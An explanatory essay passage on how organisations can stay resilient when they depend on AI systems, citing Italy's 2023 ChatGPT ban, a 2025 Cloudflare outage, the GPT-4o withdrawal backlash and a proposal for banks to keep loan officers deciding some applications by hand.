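In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily forced ChatGPT offline in the country, creating an early natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian programmers' activity on GitHub, a site where people share code. Losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, and less experienced programmers even improved.

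That is weak evidence about 2026, though it was reassuring at the time. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, so programmers had not had time to forget how they worked before it, and some Italians got round the ban. A company where AI writes 90 percent of the code and each engineer is responsible for 45 times as much code would be in a very different position if it lost access to AI.

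An AI system and its backup can also fail together. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT unavailable to many people for several hours. The fault also disrupted Claude, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

Sometimes users make it hard to withdraw a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. GPT-5 was newer and more capable, so their main loss was a model they were attached to.

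Since January 2025, European law has required banks to have a plan for leaving any outside computer service that supports a critical function, and to test at least once a year their plans for keeping computer systems running. Staff also need practice, because a written plan doesn't show that they can carry it out, and some institutions have provided it. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, nearly a decade after dropping the subject, in case an enemy disabled satellite navigation.

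A bank could do something similar by having its loan officers decide a random tenth of applications without seeing the network's answer. If the network gets 4 percent of decisions wrong and the officers get 6 percent wrong, the bank's overall error rate would rise only from 4 to 4.2 percent. The bank would gain an independent check on the network and keep a group of people who know how to lend. During an outage, these officers could handle only about a tenth of the usual applications, so most customers would have to wait, but the bank would not have to close.
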